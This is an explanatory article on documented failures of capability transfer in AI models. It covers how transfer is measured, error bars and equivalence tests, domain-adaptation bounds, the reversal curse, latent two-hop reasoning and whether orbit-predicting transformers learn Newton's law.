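# When AI capabilities fail to transfer: the documented null results and what they show

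## What a failure of transfer is and how one is shown

In machine learning, transfer is a gain on one task that comes from training on something else. A network that learned to sort photographs of animals may need fewer labelled X-rays to learn what a fracture looks like. A language model trained on a lot of program code may do better at logic puzzles. The earlier training is the source, and the task on which researchers look for the gain is the target. Much of AI today depends on transfer, because developers seldom build a system for one job from scratch. They start from a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and meant to be adapted to many tasks. They expect the broad training to help with the new task, but sometimes they measure and find no gain.

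The expectation of transfer came from earlier successes. From about 2012, computer vision researchers found that networks trained to label the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures, had learned features that worked for other visual tasks with little new data. In 2018 Google's language model BERT, trained to fill in words missing from books and Wikipedia articles, beat earlier systems on eleven language tasks after a short round of extra training on each. The first stage, broad training on large amounts of data, is now called pretraining, and further training of the pretrained model on narrower data is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. By 2020, when GPT-3 handled new tasks from a few examples in its prompt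 without fine-tuning, broad training seemed to help with nearly everything.

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) describes the field as still lacking a principled account of when transfer will succeed. In the idealised networks the paper analyses, pretraining on too little data can do harm. For now, people have to measure whether transfer happened.

### The comparison to make

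The quantity to measure is a difference:

transfer = target score with the source training − target score without it

The models trained with and without the source data take the same test and get the same target data, amount of computing and care in tuning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) define negative transfer formally in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. For a learning algorithm A, source data S and target data T, it occurs when the expected error of A(S, T) is higher than that of A(∅, T), the same algorithm run with an empty source. The algorithm has to be the same because, if a transferred model is compared with the best rival method available for the target, a shortfall may come entirely from the difference in methods.

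*How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) describes classifiers that were trained to tell pain from other infant sounds in one collection of recordings and tested on another. It reports significant negative transfer in 18 of 30 such tests. But the baseline seems to be a classifier trained on the target collection itself. A model can score well below that baseline and still do much better than it would have without any training.

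"Equal budget" can also mean two things. Someone who can download a pretrained model for free may not care how much pretraining it had, and will give both models the same budget on the target task only. A test of whether the source material itself matters should let the baseline use the whole budget, including the amount used for pretraining, perhaps on other material. The two comparisons can give different results for the same pair of models.

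Whether transfer helps or hurts also depends on how much target data there is. Wang and colleagues observe that with no labelled target examples, a model trained without the source is close to guessing, so adding the source can hardly make it worse. With many labelled target examples, even a slightly mismatched source can hurt performance. A null result with 100,000 target examples therefore does not contradict a gain with 100.

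Researchers have looked for transfer across several kinds of gap, and four of them come up again and again:

- Transfer across modality, where a modality is a kind of input or output such as text, speech, images or robot actions. A model has read that boiling water is dangerous; does it now steer a robot arm more carefully around a kettle?
- Transfer across scale. A developer trains a larger model on ten times as much web text and checks whether it has become better at long multiplication, which nobody taught it on purpose.
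- Transfer across fine-tuning. A developer drills a model on competition mathematics and hopes that it will also read contracts better.
- Transfer across domain, where the task stays the same and the data change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then adapted for a new user, whose mail looks different.

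The borders are not sharp. A model that goes from English prose to DNA sequences has changed domain and arguably modality as well.

A null result is a finding of no clear effect, either because there is no effect or because the test was too weak to detect one. In negative transfer, the source training clearly makes target performance worse. It is common enough that *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviewed about fifty approaches to overcoming it. Forgetting is a loss of ability on tasks other than the target. A model fine-tuned on contracts may get worse at arithmetic, which can be checked by repeating an arithmetic test it took before the fine-tuning. The same model may improve greatly on contracts, so forgetting is not evidence that transfer failed.

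### Ways to get a false null

A baseline is the simpler or untrained alternative against which researchers measure a gain. Almost any pretrained model looks good against a weak baseline. If researchers later use a simple but well-built baseline instead, the gain may disappear, and that null result is better evidence than the earlier success. In an ablation, a related check, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. For example, they might replace the pretrained weights with random ones and leave everything else unchanged.

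Bad training settings, such as a poorly chosen learning rate or number of passes through the data, can make a good model perform badly. Researchers who try fifty settings for their own method and only one for the baseline can therefore report transfer that didn't happen. Doing the reverse can hide transfer that did. A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of tries over comparable ranges, then runs the final test on data that wasn't used to choose the settings.

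The scoring rule can also affect the result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) took one fixed model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. Measured accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. That was one model on one task, but few transfer effects are nearly that large. A fine-tuned model that has learned a new way of phrasing its answers could look as if it had learned nothing. The instructions matter too, because some models can solve a two-step question when they write out the steps but not when they must answer at once. A null result for reasoning without written steps, called latent reasoning, therefore doesn't establish a null result for written reasoning.

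One safeguard against an insensitive test is a positive control, a condition in which the effect is known to exist. If an experiment misses the effect there, its failure to find transfer is weak evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier design by Kaplan that included positive controls and the opposite check, a comparison of two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

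### Four points on two hundred questions

Chance can also produce a difference that looks like transfer. For example, a model without the source training might answer 60% of 200 questions correctly, and a model with it might answer 64% of a separate 200, even if the training had no effect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 3.46 points for the first model and 3.39 for the second. For the difference, one squares the two, adds them and takes the root, which comes to 4.85 points. The 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

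4 ± 1.96 × 4.85, or roughly −5.5 to +13.5 points

So the data are equally compatible with source training having lowered the model's score by five points and with it having raised the score by thirteen. They don't show whether transfer occurred. It would be accurate to report that the experiment found no significant transfer, but a mistake to conclude from this that the source training does not help, as people often do.

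Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true gain here were 4 points, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 13% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 2,300 questions per model. With 200 questions per model, power reaches 80% only for gains of about 14 points or more, and many interesting gains are smaller.

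Researchers can reduce the noise without using ten times as many questions. One way is to give both models the same questions and compare their results question by question. Say they disagree on 40 of 200, and the model with the source training wins 24 of those and loses 16. The gain is still 4 points, but the interval narrows to about −2.2 to +10.2, because the questions that both models find easy or hard no longer add noise. Another way is to have each model answer every question several times and take the average. In Miller's invented example, with 198 shared questions, a test with one answer per question can reliably detect gaps of 13.2 points or more, and ten answers bring that down to 7.5. Averaging helps more when more of the noise comes from randomness in the models' answers, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this randomness typically outweighs the luck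 of which questions are in the test.

Other corrections make the interval wider. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, and on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. People who make many comparisons will also find some gaps by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

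None of these formulas accounts for random variation between training runs. Singh's work suggests how much this could matter. Singh compared two methods of compressing a model, each of which uses a small sample of text for calibration, and found that redrawing the sample could reverse which method did better in 5 of 8 comparisons. A transfer experiment with one training run per condition has a similar uncertainty that its error bars leave out.

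Small samples are a bigger problem in other fields. Trials of uplift, meaning how much access to a model improves what people can do, need human participants, so a laboratory trial can easily end in a null result with a very wide uncertainty interval. Researchers and journals also tend to publish positive results more often than null or negative ones, and this publication bias skews the published literature.

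### Evidence that a gain is absent

An experiment can rule out effects large enough to matter, though it cannot show that an effect is exactly zero. The usual method is the equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the data would be surprising if the true gain were 5 points or more, and one for whether they would be surprising if the true loss were 5 points or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher may conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 points. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between −5 and +5.

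In the example above, the 90% interval runs from about −4 to +12, so the equivalence test fails. The result is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to zero, an outcome Lakens calls "undetermined". If each model had instead answered 2,000 questions, with scores of 60% and 60.5%, the 90% interval would run from about −2 to +3. That would be evidence against a gain of 5 points, but not against a gain of 2. With separate question sets, an 80% chance of passing the test at ±5 points requires about 1,640 questions per model even if the true difference is zero, and ±2 points requires more than 10,000. If the only question is whether the source training helps, the upper test alone is enough.

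The two kinds of test can both give significant results on the same data when there is an effect but it is too small to matter. In a worked example from the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups differ in average mood by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and the researchers regard anything under half a point as too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the gap is significantly different from zero and also significantly smaller than half a point.

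Whether a difference is too small to matter depends on the margin, which researchers have to justify. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether models did equally well in both languages, using a margin of ±10 points. All 12 models in the analysis passed, but four of them showed a detectable difference on matched puzzles, of up to 4.8 points. That margin seems fine for checking whether two versions of a benchmark are about equally hard, but a paper on transfer might well report a gain of 4.8 points as its main result.

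Claims of "no difference" rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. A claim of "no transfer" is the same kind of claim. Singh's own sample-size estimates are somewhat optimistic. For equivalence within ±2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Singh estimates that both models must answer the same 2,164 questions. Lakens's formula, which allows for the confidence interval extending past either end of the margin, gives about 3,000 for the same rate of disagreement between the models.

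### What theory guarantees

Mathematics can say something about transfer before anyone runs an experiment, at least for changes of domain. The best-known result comes from Ben-David and colleagues. It concerns models that sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam, and for any such model h it states:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong on the kind of data it learned from. The divergence measures how different the inputs look in the two domains, as far as this type of model can tell. Two models of this type may disagree with each other more often on inputs from one domain than on inputs from the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference for any pair of models, and the ½ cancels the doubling. Estimating it requires no labels. Roughly, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs,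 and if it does badly, the divergence is small. The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence from a limited sample. λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single model of this type can achieve.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h\*. On the target, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

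λ is the awkward part, since measuring it takes labels from the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that adaptation may fail even at zero divergence, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built a neat example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 on a line, and target inputs between 1 and 2. One simple rule labels all of them correctly. Now slide both groups onto the stretch from 0 to 1, as a method that tries to make the domains look alike might do. The inputs match perfectly, but every point that carries a 1 in the source carries a 0 in the target, and the reverse. The divergence is zero, λ has jumped from 0 to 1, and a model with no errors on the source is wrong about the whole target.

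The bound is an upper limit on error, so a large right-hand side does not predict failure. If the spam filter has a source error of 5%, half the divergence is 20 points and λ is 4%, the filter will be wrong on at most 29% of the new user's mail. Its actual error could be 29% or 3%. If the terms add up to 100% or more, the bound rules out no error rate. Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found all of them vacuous in this way. Transfer is also the difference between the scores of a model with source training and one without. The bound does not measure that difference because it leaves out the second model.

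Predicting failure requires a lower bound on the error, which Zhao and colleagues proved for a special case. If a method forces the model to represent the two domains alike, but the classes occur at different rates in each (more spam in one inbox than in the other), the errors in the two domains cannot both be small.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a more general negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They asked which assumptions guarantee success for a learner that has labelled source examples but only unlabelled target examples. A popular assumption is covariate shift, under which the inputs change between domains but any given input would get the same label in both. They showed that covariate shift is not enough when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate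 shift. The impossibility proof uses two possible targets that look identical to the learner and have opposite labels. Whatever the learner outputs, its error rates on the two add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. More source data does not help. In a follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

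These worst-case theorems show that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed on every pair of domains that meets the stated conditions. They do not show how often real pairs are that difficult. They also assume that the learner never sees a labelled target example, so they do not apply to fine-tuning on labelled examples from the target task.

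## Experiments with invented facts and simulated physics

Transfer is hard to test on real facts because hardly anyone knows exactly what was in a large language model's pretraining data. Suppose the data included the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space", and the model correctly answers "Who was the first woman in space?" It may have inferred the answer from that sentence, or the fact may also have appeared in the reverse order elsewhere in the data. If the model answers incorrectly, it may never have learned the fact.

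Researchers can remove both doubts by inventing the facts. They make up a composer and a piece of music, then train the model on a sentence that links the two. As a positive control, they check that the model can repeat the link, and then they ask for something that follows from it. The answer appears nowhere in the pretraining data, so the model can't have memorised it. Chance is also easy to calculate, since with 30 invented names a random guess is right 3.3% of the time. Simulated physics has a similar advantage, because whoever wrote the simulation knows which law produced the data.

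### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the simplest inferences, that if A is B, then B is A. The researchers had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for fictitious celebrities and paired them at random. Thirty celebrities appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another thirty only with the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three groups, then asked it about the first two in wordings it had not seen.

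When the training sentences put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model could go from description to name 96.7% of the time. It could go from name to description 0.1% of the time. For the name-first group the figures were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50% is partly a matter of scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

The researchers tried to eliminate the failure by varying the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama-1, enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents and using a different fine-tuning method, but none of these changes helped. In a separate experiment, they replaced the celebrities with instructions about how to answer certain questions. Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the instruction gave the question before the answer and below 7% when it gave the answer first.

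Exact-match scoring could still miss weak learning, because a model might make the right name a hundred times more probable and still never produce it. So Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability the model gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random name from the same set. They did this for four model sizes, with three training runs each, and none of the 12 comparisons was significant. By the standards of equivalence testing, a non-significant result on 30 names is weak evidence of no effect. But in 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was slightly more probable on average than the correct one. The runs share the same facts, so this doesn't prove harm, but it makes a hidden gain unlikely.

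Berglund and colleagues argue that a language model should learn a fact in both orders even if it is trained only to predict text and has no reason to draw conclusions. People often state the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor that has seen one order should assign a higher probability to the other, but GPT-3 did not do so in this experiment.

To test real facts, the researchers took 1,000 celebrities from the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for the child of each parent, allowing ten attempts per question, and GPT-4 gave the right name at least once for 33% of the pairs. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied, so the gap on those pairs is 100% against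 33%, wider than the two reported percentages suggest.

The authors acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than their experiments with invented celebrities. They could not see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry, so that training is unlikely to fully explain it.

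### Why the learning goes one way

GPT-3 and Llama are autoregressive models, which learn by predicting each word from the words before it. When such a model trains on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", its weights are adjusted to make the title more probable after the name. Because the name comes first, the model predicts it only from the text before it, not from the title. An ideal learner might also add Hawthorne to its representation of the title, but the training signal doesn't reward that, which is why Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic".

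GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed the invented facts with 97% to 100% accuracy when the sentence stating the fact was in the prompt. The attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier words in the text, can then find the title and copy the name beside it, so the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights. The models can therefore perform the inference, but training on a fact in one direction doesn't transfer to recalling it in the other.

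Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer and fixed attention. The model can be pictured as a grid with a row for each person in the question and a column for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the value in Alice's row under Bob. But in Bob's row, Alice ends up with the same value as every other wife, so when asked for Bob's wife, the model rates all the candidates equally, much as GPT-3 did in the likelihood test.

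Ma and colleagues then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which carry no information about who is married to whom. Among the grids that fit the training data, gradient descent tends towards a simple one, meaning one with a small nuclear norm. Once the grid also has to map every name to itself, the simplest fit gives Alice a higher value in Bob's row than the other wives. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which idealises what pretraining provides. In practice, a pretrained model with a billion parameters got up to 50% of reversals right with the extra sentences and almost none without them.

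So the reversal curse is not a fixed property of transformers. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) avoided it in another way, by giving each entity a single symbol instead of a name made of several pieces of text. They trained standard transformers on many facts in both directions and some in only one, then tested the missing directions. The models' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. (This score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.) When the researchers gave the entities two-part names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

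They suggest two causes, both involving binding, the linking of scattered pieces of information into a single concept. The first is that a model represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads about her but in its upper layers when it is about to output her name, and nothing in training forces the two representations to match. The second is interference between similar names, because a weight update about one Mary also shifts the model's representation of the others.

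To test the first idea, Wang and Sun had the model predict an internal representation of the next entity instead of its name, so that the same representation served in both roles. Reversal then worked, but less well as the model got deeper and as more entities shared a name. In deeper models, performance could drop to nearly zero when 20 entities shared each first or last name. Adding a memory layer that keeps entities apart helped a great deal, but only in combination with the first change. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they built the solution around this one task and had to know in advance where in the network the concepts were. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* similarly reports that models trained from scratch on invented networks of relations developed an internal structure that let them infer some unseen reverse facts.

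### Does filling in blanks fix it?

A more popular remedy changes what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept ordinary prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names left intact, and this also helped. *Understanding the Reversal Curse Mitigation in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reported that, among newer models, LLaDA, which writes by filling in blanks in any order, succeeded on reversal tasks where Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 did very poorly.

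*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined how this works. In one of its datasets, a small model was trained on 39,800 short statements about invented entities. Nearly every fact appeared in both directions, but 200 appeared only in the forward direction. Ordinary next-word training left the model near 0% on the missing reversals, despite the many examples of reversal in the data. Training it to fill in blanks brought it to about 100%. On the fictitious celebrities, BERT reached 86.4% with blank-filling, and Google's Gemma 3 reached 45.0% with a version adapted for left-to-right models.

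In an ablation, the researchers stopped blanking out the source entity, the A in "A is B", and blanked only the other words. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. In the successful models, the representation of a reversed fact was also far from that of the original. A simple linear classifier could not tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to certain other facts, including unrelated facts in the left-to-right model. The models seem to store the two directions as separate entries, although the classifier could have missed a nonlinear link between them.

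A model that can answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" only because its training made it recover the composer from the title has practised something close to the target task, so its success is less clearly a case of transfer. Such training is a useful fix, but the null result for ordinary training stands. However, Jeon, Shin and colleagues note a gap in this account in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Filling the blank in "*blank* is B" teaches a model to recover A when A stands before B, but in the test A comes after B, so the model must still carry something over from one position to the other. Ma and colleagues' result looks more like real transfer because their training data contained no reversed facts, although reversal still fails about half the time.

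Extra compute at test time helps a little. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models failed on questions about fictitious celebrities even with several attempts. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering got some of the reversed questions right, but putting the facts in the prompt worked best.

### Combining two facts without writing anything down

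A second line of experiments tests latent reasoning, which is reasoning without writing out the steps. A two-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. For example, to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model must identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Models do this well when they can first write "The performer is John Lennon". Whether they can do it without writing that step matters partly for safety, because developers hope to supervise models by reading their written reasoning.

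Tests on real facts can mislead. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" without working out the year, because Johansson and the United States often appear in the same texts. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

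Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, instead made up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in its own document and 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, so that the models could practise. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

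The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability of each answer, and they found that the models gave the correct cities no higher probability than cities from a shuffled list.

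Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order. A transformer processes a question layer by layer, so it has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If the first fact is stored in a later layer, the model retrieves the spouse's name too late to use it. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, which should give an accuracy near 50%. The researchers trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed at chance. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for internally representing the middle person, Hay, while it processed the question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

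Three other changes did work. Llama 3 could combine facts from the same training document, and it could combine facts in the prompt, even with ten irrelevant chains of facts mixed in. The third and most informative change was to pair an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught the model that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 datasets, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out any reasoning first. It needed the real fact to answer, so 65% is a rough ceiling for the combined questions, and the model reached nearly a third of it. This is solid evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, because no document could have contained the combined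 answer.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the middle entity causes the failure. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs Hay as an input to use the next fact. If the two representations differ, the model can't connect the facts. This is very close to Wang and Sun's first explanation of the reversal curse, and the "Alice is Alice" sentences that Ma and colleagues used for reversal come from earlier work on two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues don't explain why a real entity like Scala can serve as a bridge when an invented one can't. One guess is that Scala has appeared in both roles many times in pretraining.

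Results on real facts changed in January 2026, when Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested newer models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Greenblatt chained largely unrelated facts, so that the first and last were unlikely to appear in the same document, and built the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

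Those scores for Gemini and Opus were obtained with filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gives a model more computation before it has to answer. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning mode also can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and put the chance of a significant overestimate at slightly under 10%. This caveat doesn't apply to the other models, whose scores also rise from GPT-4 onwards.

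| Facts | How the model got them | Model | Two-hop accuracy without written steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both invented | Fine-tuning, separate documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| Both invented | Fine-tuning, same document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| One invented, one real | Fine-tuning and pretraining | Llama 3 8B | About 20% | Balesni and colleagues |
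| Both real | Pretraining | GPT-4 | 9.7% | Greenblatt |
| Both real | Pretraining | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% (46% without filler) | Greenblatt |

The last row does not refute the first, because the two tests differ in almost every respect. Greenblatt used real facts from pretraining, while Balesni and colleagues used invented ones from fine-tuning. The models and prompts also differ, and the scores are not on a common scale. Llama 3 8B, a small model, gets 20% in one test and GPT-4 gets 9.7% in the other, but this does not show that Llama 3 8B reasons better. To overturn the null result, someone would have to teach a recent model two separate invented facts and find that it can combine them.

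Greenblatt's result does refute the broader claim that language models can't do latent two-hop reasoning at all. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right 128 times out of 128.

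### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to problems Kepler's rules did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

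The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect on systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then tested whether it could use what it had learned for other tasks.

Their method, the inductive bias probe, rests on the idea that a learner reveals its assumptions when it has to generalise from very few examples. It works like this:

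1. Choose the theory that the model might have learned and write down its state, the quantities on which everything depends. For Newtonian mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different randomly chosen formula.
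3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset, and have all the copies make predictions for the same new inputs.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. If two inputs have nearly the same state, each copy should give them similar answers, whatever formula it learned. If their states are very different, the answers should often differ.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly, and check how closely the transformer's pattern follows the oracle's.

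The orbit model's answers corresponded poorly to the state of the system. They were similar for systems in very different states and different for systems in nearly the same state.

In a more concrete test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran on its predictions a symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. The formula was different for each of the five samples,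 and always nonsense. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the oracle.

The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer because the oracle receives the masses, while the transformer has to infer them from the motion. This is hard because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. But this can't explain the failure on our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that the masses cancelled out. The answer then depended only on the planet's position, which the model could read from its input. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

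Measuring transfer requires a comparison with a model that skipped the pretraining, so comparing the transformer with an oracle also doesn't measure it. Vafa and colleagues made the required comparison for the board game Othello. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 for treating identical boards alike and 0.84 for telling different boards apart. After pretraining on millions of games, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. Mamba, another type of network, improved from 0.30 to 0.68 on the first measure and fell from 0.93 to 0.73 on the second. So pretraining changed what information the models used, rather than simply failing to help. In further tests, the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models had apparently learned only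 as much about the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit failure to particular design choices and changed them. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had only partly learned which bins lie next to each other. A model that represents positions imprecisely can't compute distances accurately, let alone forces.

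Plain numbers avoid that problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues think this is because small errors build up as the model predicts step after step, until the planet crashes into the sun or flies away. When they added random noise to the positions during training, the model learned to correct for such errors. With the noise level tuned, plain numbers beat bins at every amount of data they tried.

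Even then the model learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's law of force. The researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). Their last change was to show the model only the two most recent positions instead of a hundred. Two positions are enough to calculate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that Newton's law requires, but they are not much use for fitting an ellipse. With this change, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to roughly 0.9 for the ellipse.

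This shows that the original null result depended on the setup and is not a general limit of transformers, but it does not fully reverse that result. Liu and colleagues worked with a simpler problem, one planet around a sun whose mass never changed. They looked for the force inside the network but did not repeat the test the original model had failed, which was fine-tuning to predict forces in new systems. They also chose the two-position window because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The model with the long window predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about prediction would have ended up with a Keplerian model.

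### From invented data to natural data

An invented fact appears only in the form the experimenter chose. Real facts tend to appear many times, in both orders and next to related facts, and Berglund and colleagues expect this variety to hide the reversal curse much of the time. Golovneva and colleagues argue that it can't hide the curse completely, even with trillions of words of training text, because most people and things are rarely mentioned. Both could be right, in which case a model would do well on Tereshkova and badly on Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who is rarely mentioned. A test on 30 invented celebrities can't show how many real facts are like those about Pfeiffer.

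It is also unclear how closely fine-tuning on thousands of paraphrases of a small set of invented facts resembles pretraining. The resemblance seems close for the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues cite a separate group that trained models from scratch on invented data and found the same failure. They also cite work on pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters, in which training examples influenced an answer much more when they presented the two entities in the same order as the question. The resemblance seems weak for two-hop reasoning, since models that failed with two invented facts partly succeeded when one was replaced with a real fact. Balesni and colleagues warn that their null result could be an artefact of this training setup. Each middle person in their data appeared in only two facts, and earlier work on small transformers suggests that the ratio of combined questions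 to single facts affects whether a model learns to combine them.

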